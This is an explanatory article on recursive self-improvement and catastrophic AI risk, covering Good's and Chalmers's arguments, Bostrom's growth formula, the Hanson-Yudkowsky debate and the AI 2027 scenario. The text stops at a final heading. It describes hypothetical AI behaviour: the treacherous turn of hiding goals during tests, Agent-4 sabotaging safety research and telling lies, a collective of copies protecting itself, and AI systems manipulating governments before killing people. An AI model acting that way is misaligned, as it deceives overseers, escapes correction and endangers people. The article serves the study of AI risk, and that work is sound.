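# Recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic AI risk: the runaway scenario, its technical claims and the gradual alternatives

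## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is the use of artificial intelligence to build better artificial intelligence, which is then used to build still better systems. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by statisticians, philosophers and science fiction writers. AI companies now discuss it as a possible stage of their own work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The company writes that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system that can design and develop its own successor unaided.

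If AI builds better AI, progress might run away, and the result might be a catastrophe. Either could happen without the other, though people tend to judge them together. Runaway progress that stayed under human direction might bring cures and wealth. AI could also push people out of important decisions without any runaway progress.

Writers do not agree on what the term covers. Anthropic reserves it for the fully autonomous case. *ReSI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes mere self-modification, and improvement within a fixed algorithm, from a process in which each version is better at optimising later versions. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses a much wider definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He includes systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones, whether people do almost all the work or AI does all of it,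 and whether the loop explodes or fizzles out. The wide sense is more useful here because requiring full automation or acceleration by definition would prejudge the question.

### Good's argument

Nearly every later discussion starts from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
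2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

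The danger appears only in that closing proviso. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The weak point in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which he does not prove. His definition guarantees only one machine that is better at design than people are. An explosion requires a long series of machines, each better than the last by a margin that does not shrink toward zero. The definition does not guarantee such a series, because a machine with twice its makers' talent for design may face a design problem four times as hard.

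In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds the missing premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It says, roughly, that a gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in the ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and lists ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He also notes that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations, perhaps a hundred, to get far beyond human ability. The argument would also work with programming ability in place of intelligence, if better programmers could write still better programmers and if programming ability went along with other skills that people care about.

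So the explosion is a conjecture about rates of return, which can be tested against evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), singles out Good's "unquestionably" for the same reason, since an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to wait for a scarce input.

### How developers build a model, and where AI helps

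I. J. Good pictured a machine designing machines, but today's frontier models, the most capable available, are developed through a long process that involves many people.

Developers first collect and filter text, code, images and recordings. In pretraining, they run this data through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure changes the parameters until the network predicts well what comes next in a passage. Post-training turns this predictor into a usable assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that solve a problem or follow an instruction. Alongside these runs, the company conducts experiments, many of them small trials of ideas that may not end up in the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and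 final training runs only 10 per cent. To deploy the finished model, the company tests it, installs it in data centres and opens it to users.

AI can now help at each of these stages, though very unevenly. Models can sort training data or write more of it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that this already happens through "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and whose worked solutions can be used to post-train the next model. Other data work is harder to automate. For example, it may be some time before an AI system can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers (Hindustan Times, *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, June 2026).

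The same article describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms. AlphaEvolve found better ways to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, and this sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1 per cent. It also proposed a new way to spread work across Google's data centres, which saved 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide.

Experiments show most clearly how AI can help improve AI, and the limits of that help. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had spent months cutting the time needed to train Nanochat, a small chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to Autoresearch, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks without supervision). Two days later training took one hour and 48 minutes, and after five more days it took one hour and 39 minutes. The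 agent found changes Karpathy had missed, such as better starting values for the run, though he thought none of them was particularly novel.

In this episode, one AI system improved the recipe for another, and neither rewrote itself. The resulting chatbot, about as capable as those of 2019, is much too weak to take over the research and produce further improvements.

"Self-improvement" normally means building a successor, because a language model's abilities lie in its parameters, which nobody can usefully revise line by line as a programmer revises code. To get a much better model, developers train a new one. The term can also mean a program rewriting itself. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, recounts that more than twenty years ago Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would prove mathematically which changes to its own code would make it more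 intelligent, and then make them. Such proofs have turned out to be extremely hard to construct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the recursion in the whole research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment. On this account, improvement is recursive if the gains of one cycle increase the capacity for further gains, wherever in the system they arise.

People still do two important jobs in this process, choosing the goals and checking the results. Anthropic reports that Claude lags well behind skilled staff at choosing goals, even though it can match or beat them at running a well-specified experiment. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist whom Schlak interviewed, regards verification as the real gap, because if an AI system cannot tell whether its own work is good, the loop may stop after one round.

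### Four claims under one name

"AI is improving itself" can mean at least four things. Cunningham and colleagues define each one and complain that writers often conflate them.

| The claim | Name | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps AI research | Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow |
| AI can do all of AI research | R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
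| Progress then speeds up by itself | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to accelerate progress in capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute |
| Capabilities become infinite | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

Many writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, rather than literally infinite growth. This is the sense that matters for safety, because a society could become unable to cope long before growth approached infinity.

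No claim in the table implies the one below it. AI can help with AI research indefinitely without fully automating it. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably contribute to their own production in some way. Even if AI were able to do research jobs, slow adoption or regulation could keep people in them.

Progress can fade even after AI development is fully automated. In a numerical example from Chalmers, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, which yields a 2.5 per cent gain in the one after, and so on. Each generation improves on the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

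Whether growth accelerates depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If a one per cent advance in algorithms raises the pace of further advances by more than one per cent, counting every route by which the gain feeds back, growth accelerates. At exactly one per cent, growth stays exponential, and below that the growth rate declines. The standard growth equation quantifies this condition. The condition does not require full automation. Human researchers may still be at work during a self-sustaining acceleration, provided that growth in their numbers is not what drives it.

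The acceleration may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI rapidly becomes better at optimising AI algorithms while its value to the rest of the economy lags behind. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until that part has little room for improvement. For example, low-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in efficiency.

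On paper, self-improvement can even produce infinite capabilities in finite time. A standard way to get this result is to let each generation arrive sooner than the last. In a version Chalmers retells, AI researchers double their own computing speed after two years, again after one more year, then after six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord shows that the result depends on the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes. If this stays fixed, capabilities cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements become. He also describes growth that is faster than any exponential and never stops accelerating, but is still finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite, because the model would stop holding once physical or practical limits were reached.

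### What a loop can do

In a process that feeds on its own output, gains may grow or die out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes the two outcomes with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If one unit of progress makes researchers 6 per cent more productive and the next unit 4 per cent harder to achieve, the number is 1.5, and gains compound from one development cycle to the next. If the boost is 3 per cent, the number is 0.75, and each gain leads to a smaller one.

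Speed alone does not show whether a laboratory is above or below 1. A company that doubles its staff and its chips may advance quickly while the number stays below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. The number can also fall again as a research approach stops producing gains. In Burtsev's model, several companies that are each below 1 on their own can form an industry above 1 by learning from each other. These results come from a deliberately simple model, not from measurements of real companies, but they show why a steep benchmark chart cannot settle the argument.

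A loop can also degrade if each system passes its faults to the next. For instance, models trained carelessly on the output of earlier models may lose quality with each generation and end up less capable.

A collapse of human control is a different event, and it can happen while the system keeps getting better at its work. Anthropic describes one way this could happen. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. As models build their successors, this misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Tests of skill might never reveal the problem, since a system with the wrong aims can still do excellent engineering. Evidence that careless self-training degrades models is therefore little reassurance about control, unless the models degrade before they become powerful enough to be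 dangerous.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. These terms describe how long takeoff lasts, not when it begins. AI could reach human level soon and still take decades to far surpass it.

The length of a takeoff determines how much time people have to notice and fix mistakes. The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of a slow takeoff in which AI has reached the average human level but some people remain smarter for fifty years. Those people could work with the systems as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions for cooperation. In a fast takeoff, people would have to do the same work within months or beforehand. Ord adds that larger jumps between successive models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the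 harmful effects of moderately powerful systems.

Good's argument is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Chalmers, who defends a version of it, takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the last step to superintelligence.

Views about catastrophe fall into three groups. The first expects a sudden or fast explosion, either in a single system that improves itself and escapes control, the case that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom made famous, or in a company that has automated its own research. The second expects catastrophe to come gradually as AI systems outcompete people as decision-makers in government and commerce, one of the scenarios that the physicist Max Tegmark offers in the Hindustan Times article. The third expects no runaway because frictions will slow growth until it levels off in an S-shaped curve,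 although Genewein and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows where on the curve the slowdown would begin.

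## One system improves itself and escapes control

The best-known account of an AI catastrophe centres on a single machine. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it in blog posts such as *Hard Takeoff* (2008) and in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

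### From self-improvement to loss of control

The scenario begins with a system that can improve its own design. Good assumed a machine far better than people at every intellectual task, but Yudkowsky thinks a much less capable one would be enough. Natural selection produced human minds without foresight, so the process that designs a mind need not be as clever as the result. He guesses that the threshold lies between a program that merely speeds up other programs and an AI as talented as the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster than any person and running in many copies. He admits that the guess rests mostly on ignorance.

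The system then uses each gain to find the next one. People have never been able to do this with their own minds. Farming, science and computers made societies far more productive, but nobody could use that productivity to get a larger brain or faster neurons. A program could rewrite its own methods and rent or steal more hardware.

Human ability would not be a natural stopping point. Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, and Yudkowsky infers that the last stretch is comparatively easy. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from 2008, he guesses that human brains surpassed chimpanzee brains because one improvement led to another. This evidence is only suggestive, because engineers do not follow the path evolution took. Yudkowsky himself points out that chess programs overtook people by methods that gave them no other human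 skill.

In the next stage, a system whose aims conflict with its developers' aims conceals the conflict. If it resisted openly while it was weak, the developers would correct it or switch it off, so cooperating serves its aims better. It therefore behaves in tests as a safe system would and stops cooperating only once nobody can stop it, a pattern Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. On this account, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, at least for a system able to reason about its own situation.

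The system then needs power in the physical world. In Yudkowsky's illustration, it first exhausts the quick improvements available through software and rented machines. By then it is smart enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which build faster processors. Yudkowsky's general point, which does not depend on this technology, is that nobody can reliably list the options open to something smarter than they are, much as people in the eleventh century could not have listed those of the twenty-first.

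At this stage the system has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether that is a disaster depends on its aims. Yudkowsky gives three reasons to expect the worst unless developers solve a hard technical problem beforehand:

- Almost any goal can go with great intelligence. A system that knows which actions would produce the most paperclips needs only to act on that knowledge to become a very capable maker of paperclips.
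- Human values are complicated, and a short instruction such as "make people happy" does not capture them.
- Most goals are easier to reach with more matter, energy and computing power, so a system need not hate people to harm them. In his words, "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else".

In this scenario, humans go extinct or survive with no say in their future. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to modern methods by stressing that developers grow today's models through training and do not write their aims line by line. A developer can reward the behaviour it wants and still not know what aims the training has produced.

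### Why the growth might be sudden

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that a program that improves itself is unlikely to do so gradually. He starts with the example of a bond, which yields a steady income if the owner spends the interest but compounds if the interest buys more bonds. Human researchers have produced roughly exponential progress with brains that stayed the same. If the researchers themselves improved, he argues, it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve. Either improvements would stop yielding further improvements and the process would die out, or it would take off. A gradual takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

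Readers objected at once. One pointed out that the growth rate in the compounding equation could be 2 per cent a year or 2 per cent a minute, so the equation alone doesn't show whether a takeoff would be slow or fast. Another, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while declining to make quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing an object's exact path. He argued that the range of possible speeds is enormous and that people would find only a small part of it manageable.

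Phil had a better answer to this than to the original claim. People do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and even a very capable system would depend for a time on people to build its parts. This is a specific reason to expect the first stage to run at a human pace rather than a random speed. The keyhole argument might still hold for later stages, but defending it would require evidence about how quickly the system could stop depending on human suppliers.

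Yudkowsky offers some mechanisms for sudden change. In one, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents others, and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and each would run on far more hardware. He expects another jump when a system can do AI theory as human researchers do, because it could then redesign the methods that produced it as well as adjust its code.

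How quickly each improvement leads to the next matters as much as its size. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of short-lived fragments. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

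An improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a late neutron, and a better algorithm that the system can install today is like an immediate one. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to separate three outcomes. In a fizzle, each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and a million artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one. In a combustion, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. In an explosion, a system gets large returns quickly, without waiting for new infrastructure. He presents the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence that intelligence behaves like uranium.

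### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom condensed the question into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into making the system more intelligent, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a further gain in intelligence requires. With *I* for intelligence, *O* for optimisation power and *R* for recalcitrance, the formula becomes d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

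In the first case, a system does all the work on itself, so optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, and recalcitrance is assumed to stay constant. Then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially as *I*(*t*) = *I*₀e^(*kt*). If *k* is 0.1 per month, intelligence doubles about every seven months. After ten months the system is 2.7 times as intelligent as it was at the start, and a thousandfold gain takes nearly six years.

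Now suppose that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. Doubling the intelligence then doubles the effort applied and halves the effort each gain requires, so the rate of improvement quadruples. With starting intelligence set at 1, the equation is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², which gives *I*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *kt*). With the same *k* of 0.1, the first doubling takes five months, the second two and a half months, and the third about five weeks. Shortly before the end of the tenth month, the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and at the end of that month the formula gives infinity.

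The two systems start at the same rate, so they would be hard to tell apart early on. After one month, the first has gained 10.5 per cent and the second 11.1 per cent.

According to Ord, capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the waiting times for all further gains add up to a finite total. Falling recalcitrance does not guarantee this. If recalcitrance falls very slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of intelligence, the total is infinite and growth is only doubly exponential. The difference may hardly matter for human control, since capability could far exceed human ability within a short time either way.

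The formula yields an explosion only under certain assumptions about recalcitrance, which Bostrom supported with arguments but no measurements. Chalmers notes that an argument of this kind can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The exponential curve above, for instance, becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of *I*. Claims about explosive growth are therefore informative only if the measure tracks what the system can do.

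### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set out the argument in a form that lets a critic say exactly which part is wrong. In plain words it runs:

1. Within centuries there will be a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such a machine, then within decades there will be one more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is a machine more intelligent than any human, then within decades there will be a superintelligence, as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse.
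4. So there will be a superintelligence.

Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A war, a ban on the research, or a lack of interest might stop them.

The first premise rests on the argument that evolution produced human intelligence without planning it, so engineers should be able to produce it on purpose. The second rests on experience with software, which people can usually improve soon after they get it to work. Chalmers adds the exception that perfectly copying a human brain would produce a human-level machine, but improving the copying method would not make the machine more intelligent. Researchers would need a different method for that, and many fast copies of the brain might help them find it.

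The argument depends most on the third premise. This premise relies on the proportionality thesis, so design ability has to keep pace with intelligence in every generation, while the first two premises each require only a single step. The gains also have to accumulate until they reach superintelligence. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the series needs 49 generations.

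The argument doesn't specify how long the 49 generations would take. At one a month they take about four years, and at one a year they take half a century. To get "within decades", Chalmers separately assumes that machines more intelligent than people will run on hardware much faster than the brain. His argument also leaves open whether one machine or thousands would improve this way, and what they would do afterwards. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still reject Yudkowsky's scenario.

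### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson did reject it, in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He doubted that one small project could outgrow everybody else. He did not dispute that AI could transform the economy quickly, and in his own model of an economy run by emulated human brains, output doubles within months.

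Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve one another. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked whether anyone would invest in such a company. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else. He then lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

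Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a wide community of builders and users. He also said that leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrink when rivals can copy one another or have to buy from one another. Farming and industry spread much more evenly than earlier upheavals such as the origin of life, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

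Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains. He thought a better precedent was the human brain, which gave one species a lead that its relatives never closed. In his later report he explained why some leads close and others widen. China was then growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at 3, because a country that is behind can easily import knowledge. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind. An AI whose improvements worked only on its own unusual code would likewise pull further ahead, because its rivals could not copy them.

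He also argued that a project near takeoff would have little reason to sell its discovery. If a trick gave its owner overwhelming power within five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds, and using it would be worth more than any buyer would pay. He called the example too extreme to be plausible, but used it to argue that very high returns favour a single winner whatever the other conditions are.

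The two also differed over secrecy. Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the system. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Hanson thought the scenario had a small chance of happening and approved of someone preparing for it, but he feared that a dramatic story would draw attention away from more likely problems. After another debate in 2011, he still found it "quite unlikely" that an architectural innovation could take one team from tiny to world takeover within a few weeks (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*).

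### What modern AI has shown for each side

Several companies now train models of similar design, and when one takes the lead, the others have usually caught up within months. Ideas spread through papers, staff who change employers and the products themselves. The models improve through many changes to data, hardware and training, like those that Karpathy's agent found for Nanochat. Both patterns are close to what Hanson expected.

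In a comment under *Hard Takeoff*, a reader called luzr objected that a working AI would consist of a fairly small program and a vast number of learned values. The program would already be well optimised, and the values would be too tangled for the system to rearrange by thought alone. Today's neural networks match that description well. But luzr added that such a system might still build a better successor, which would leave a fast takeoff possible.

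Other developments support Yudkowsky. He had said that intelligence lies in the ability to learn many things, and he dismissed projects such as Cyc, which stored common-sense knowledge as large numbers of statements. General learning methods did prove more successful, and a single network now writes code, translates and answers questions about medicine. The conditions Yudkowsky listed for a takeoff in one place also partly hold. There are few leading projects, they keep much of their research secret, and their designs run on more hardware without splitting into separate programs.

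The record on hardware is mixed. In 2008 he suspected that a midsize cluster, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. Companies have needed huge data centres to train their best models, which makes it harder for an unknown project to surprise everyone. But a finished model needs far less equipment to run, and its owner can copy it at will.

AlphaFold, a specialised Google DeepMind program, reached one of Yudkowsky's milestones in 2020 when it predicted the structures of many proteins with high accuracy. It did not improve itself, and no molecular factories followed. Narrow tools can evidently reach some of the scenario's milestones without the general intelligence that was supposed to produce them.

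Yudkowsky had softened his position somewhat before this evidence appeared. By 2013, Hanson's arguments and the faster improvement of chess programs once their developers began sharing code had persuaded him that a takeoff spread over many projects was "not completely unthinkable". The later evidence should move readers further in that direction. It cannot settle the debate, because the two men disagreed about what happens after AI becomes better than people at AI research, and close competition before that point might not last beyond it.

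Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both are improving at the same rate. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, although it is still only three months ahead. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason why recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. An eightfold lead might not be decisive, however, since the rival might still have more computers, an army or the law on its side.

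### Four claims that can fail separately

The scenario needs growth to be fast, one system to end up with most of the power, that system to have bad aims, and people to get no second chance. Each of these could turn out false while the others hold.

Suppose the scenario is wrong only about speed, and a single system with the wrong goals pulls ahead over twenty years. People would have far more chances to notice the problem, and Hanson's remark about destroying the system would be more persuasive. Slow growth would improve the odds of safety, but people could still lose control if the system hid its goals well or if they came to depend on it.

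Even a very fast takeoff might not concentrate power in one system. Yudkowsky describes an alternative in which many AI systems trade improvements and none can improve explosively without the rest. People would not automatically share in the gains, because they could not install new algorithms in their brains as AIs could in themselves. They might end up like a poor country that cannot import technology. The result could therefore be very bad for people even if Hanson's picture of innovation is right and no single machine seizes power.

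If the claim about aims is the only one that fails, one system still quickly becomes dominant, but it does what people would want. Yudkowsky insists that a fast takeoff is not bad in itself, and at the time he hoped to bring about a good one. If the system instead faithfully obeyed its owners, the danger would lie in whoever gave the orders. Good aims in an early system also might not survive into its successors.

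Yudkowsky thinks we "probably only get one chance", because a system that has secured its position would not let anyone correct it. That is persuasive about such a system, but it does not rule out earlier failures by weaker ones. Growth might be fast and then level off while the system is brilliant at programming but unable to defeat a determined government. Or a system might overestimate itself and act too early, leaving developers with a frightening example to learn from.

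The scenario requires all four claims to be true, but they are not independent, so its probability is not simply their product, which would be 41 per cent if each claim were 80 per cent likely. Fast growth widens leads and leaves less time to discover bad aims or recover from a mistake. Someone confident of very high returns to self-improvement will therefore find the whole scenario likely, as Yudkowsky does. Someone who doubts those returns also has reason to lower their estimates for concentration and the lack of a second chance.

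## AI companies automate their own research

In 2008 Hanson asked whether anyone would invest in a company that used its own tools to make better tools. Several AI companies now raise billions of dollars with a similar plan, although they also sell their tools. In the current form of the runaway scenario, such a company sets many copies of a model to work on AI research. The copies help build a better model, and copies of that model then take over the work.

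### From coding assistant to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells this story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research, because faster research should keep it ahead.

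AI 2027 expresses AI's contribution as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate.

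| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every thinking task in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | No figure in the story |
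| Artificial superintelligence | Every thinking task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | No figure in the story |

The early gains are modest. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, and in January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but much weaker at judging which ones are worth running. About three-quarters of OpenBrain's scientists are better at this skill, which researchers call taste. Each scientist now manages a team of AI agents. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, starts using it for its own research.

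Two breakthroughs then lead to Agent-3, the superhuman coder. The first allows a model to reason in long lists of numbers instead of written words. The numbers may carry a thousand times as much information from one step to the next as words do, but people cannot read them. The second is a training cycle, iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain gets better answers than a model can give immediately by letting it think for a long time or running many copies together. It then trains a new model to reach those answers directly, and repeats the cycle. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go, learned in this way. The method already works for mathematics and code with clear right answers. In the story, it spreads to other work once models become good enough at judging quality.

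OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. This equals the labour of 1.5 million such coders, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research and extra coders help little while everyone waits for experiments to finish. By June, progress is 10 times as fast. The best human researchers still contribute taste, and research would slow by half without them. In September, 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, run at about 50 times human speed and supply the labour of 15 million people. Progress is now 50 times as fast, so a year's algorithmic progress takes a week.

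These figures allow for steep diminishing returns. OpenBrain's AI workforce is thousands of times larger than its human staff, but it speeds up the work only fiftyfold because chips for experiments are scarce. The story doesn't assume that a million AI researchers would make progress a million times as fast, so a critic has to argue that even 50 is too high. Research taste is a good place to start, because *AI 2027* says that multipliers above about 25 require AI that chooses experiments much better than the best people do.

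Even a very high multiplier does not make progress unlimited. If human researchers would exhaust the possible improvements in algorithms in five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. Whether the result is superintelligence depends on how much is left to discover, not on the multiplier.

Kokotajlo and colleagues dated the later milestones by estimating how long people alone would need for each step, then shortening that time to account for AI's help. For example, a step that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes research 10 times faster on average. Both the human-only time and the speedup are guesses, and an error in either one moves the date. In their story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year. They think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster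 or slower, or in anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### Two endings

By September 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does not share the company's aims. Training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty in only a few areas. Agent-4 ends up pursuing research and influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as obstacles. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

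Agent-3 monitors the newer model and finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when Agent-3 adds random noise to its workings. This suggests that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, while DeepCent is only two months behind.

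In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they come to depend on it, and December 2027 is probably the last month people could have kept control. The American and Chinese AIs persuade both governments to build up their arms, which gives the AIs factories and robots. The AIs then propose a peace deal that replaces them both with a joint successor, which inherits their aims. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

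In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies can no longer easily agree on what to say. Investigators then catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model that reasons in readable English. The new model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then makes rival American companies sell OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, under the control of a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials. The United States eventually makes a deal with China.

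The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, and people survive because of how they use that time. They also need a lot of luck, because Agent-4 has to leave traces, its discoveries have to be simple enough for people to follow, and the new model's written reasoning has to show what it is really doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, which seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, but they do not recommend it as a plan.

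### How a company differs from a lone machine

The race ending keeps the treacherous turn and the decisive strategic advantage from Bostrom's account, but it reaches them by a different route.

The self-improving system is now a workforce of hundreds of thousands of copies, which divide the research among themselves like the staff of a large organisation. OpenBrain constantly shuts down individual copies, and they do not resist, but the collective protects itself because it could achieve little if people dismantled it.

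People manage this workforce at first, and they give it its power. Yudkowsky's machine had to email DNA sequences to laboratories to affect the outside world, but Agent-4 never tries to leave its data centre, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it appears trustworthy. Human decisions therefore matter much more than in the older story. Staff notice the warning signs, the press publishes them and a committee votes on them. The committee can still make the wrong choice, and stopping looks dangerous because a rival is only two months behind.

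The process is also slower than the takeoff Yudkowsky described, which he thought might take weeks or even hours. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, and in the race ending people live alongside superintelligence for another two and a half years. A government that knew what was happening could do a great deal in nine months, although few have ever written and enforced a major new law that quickly.

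### How the forecast has fared

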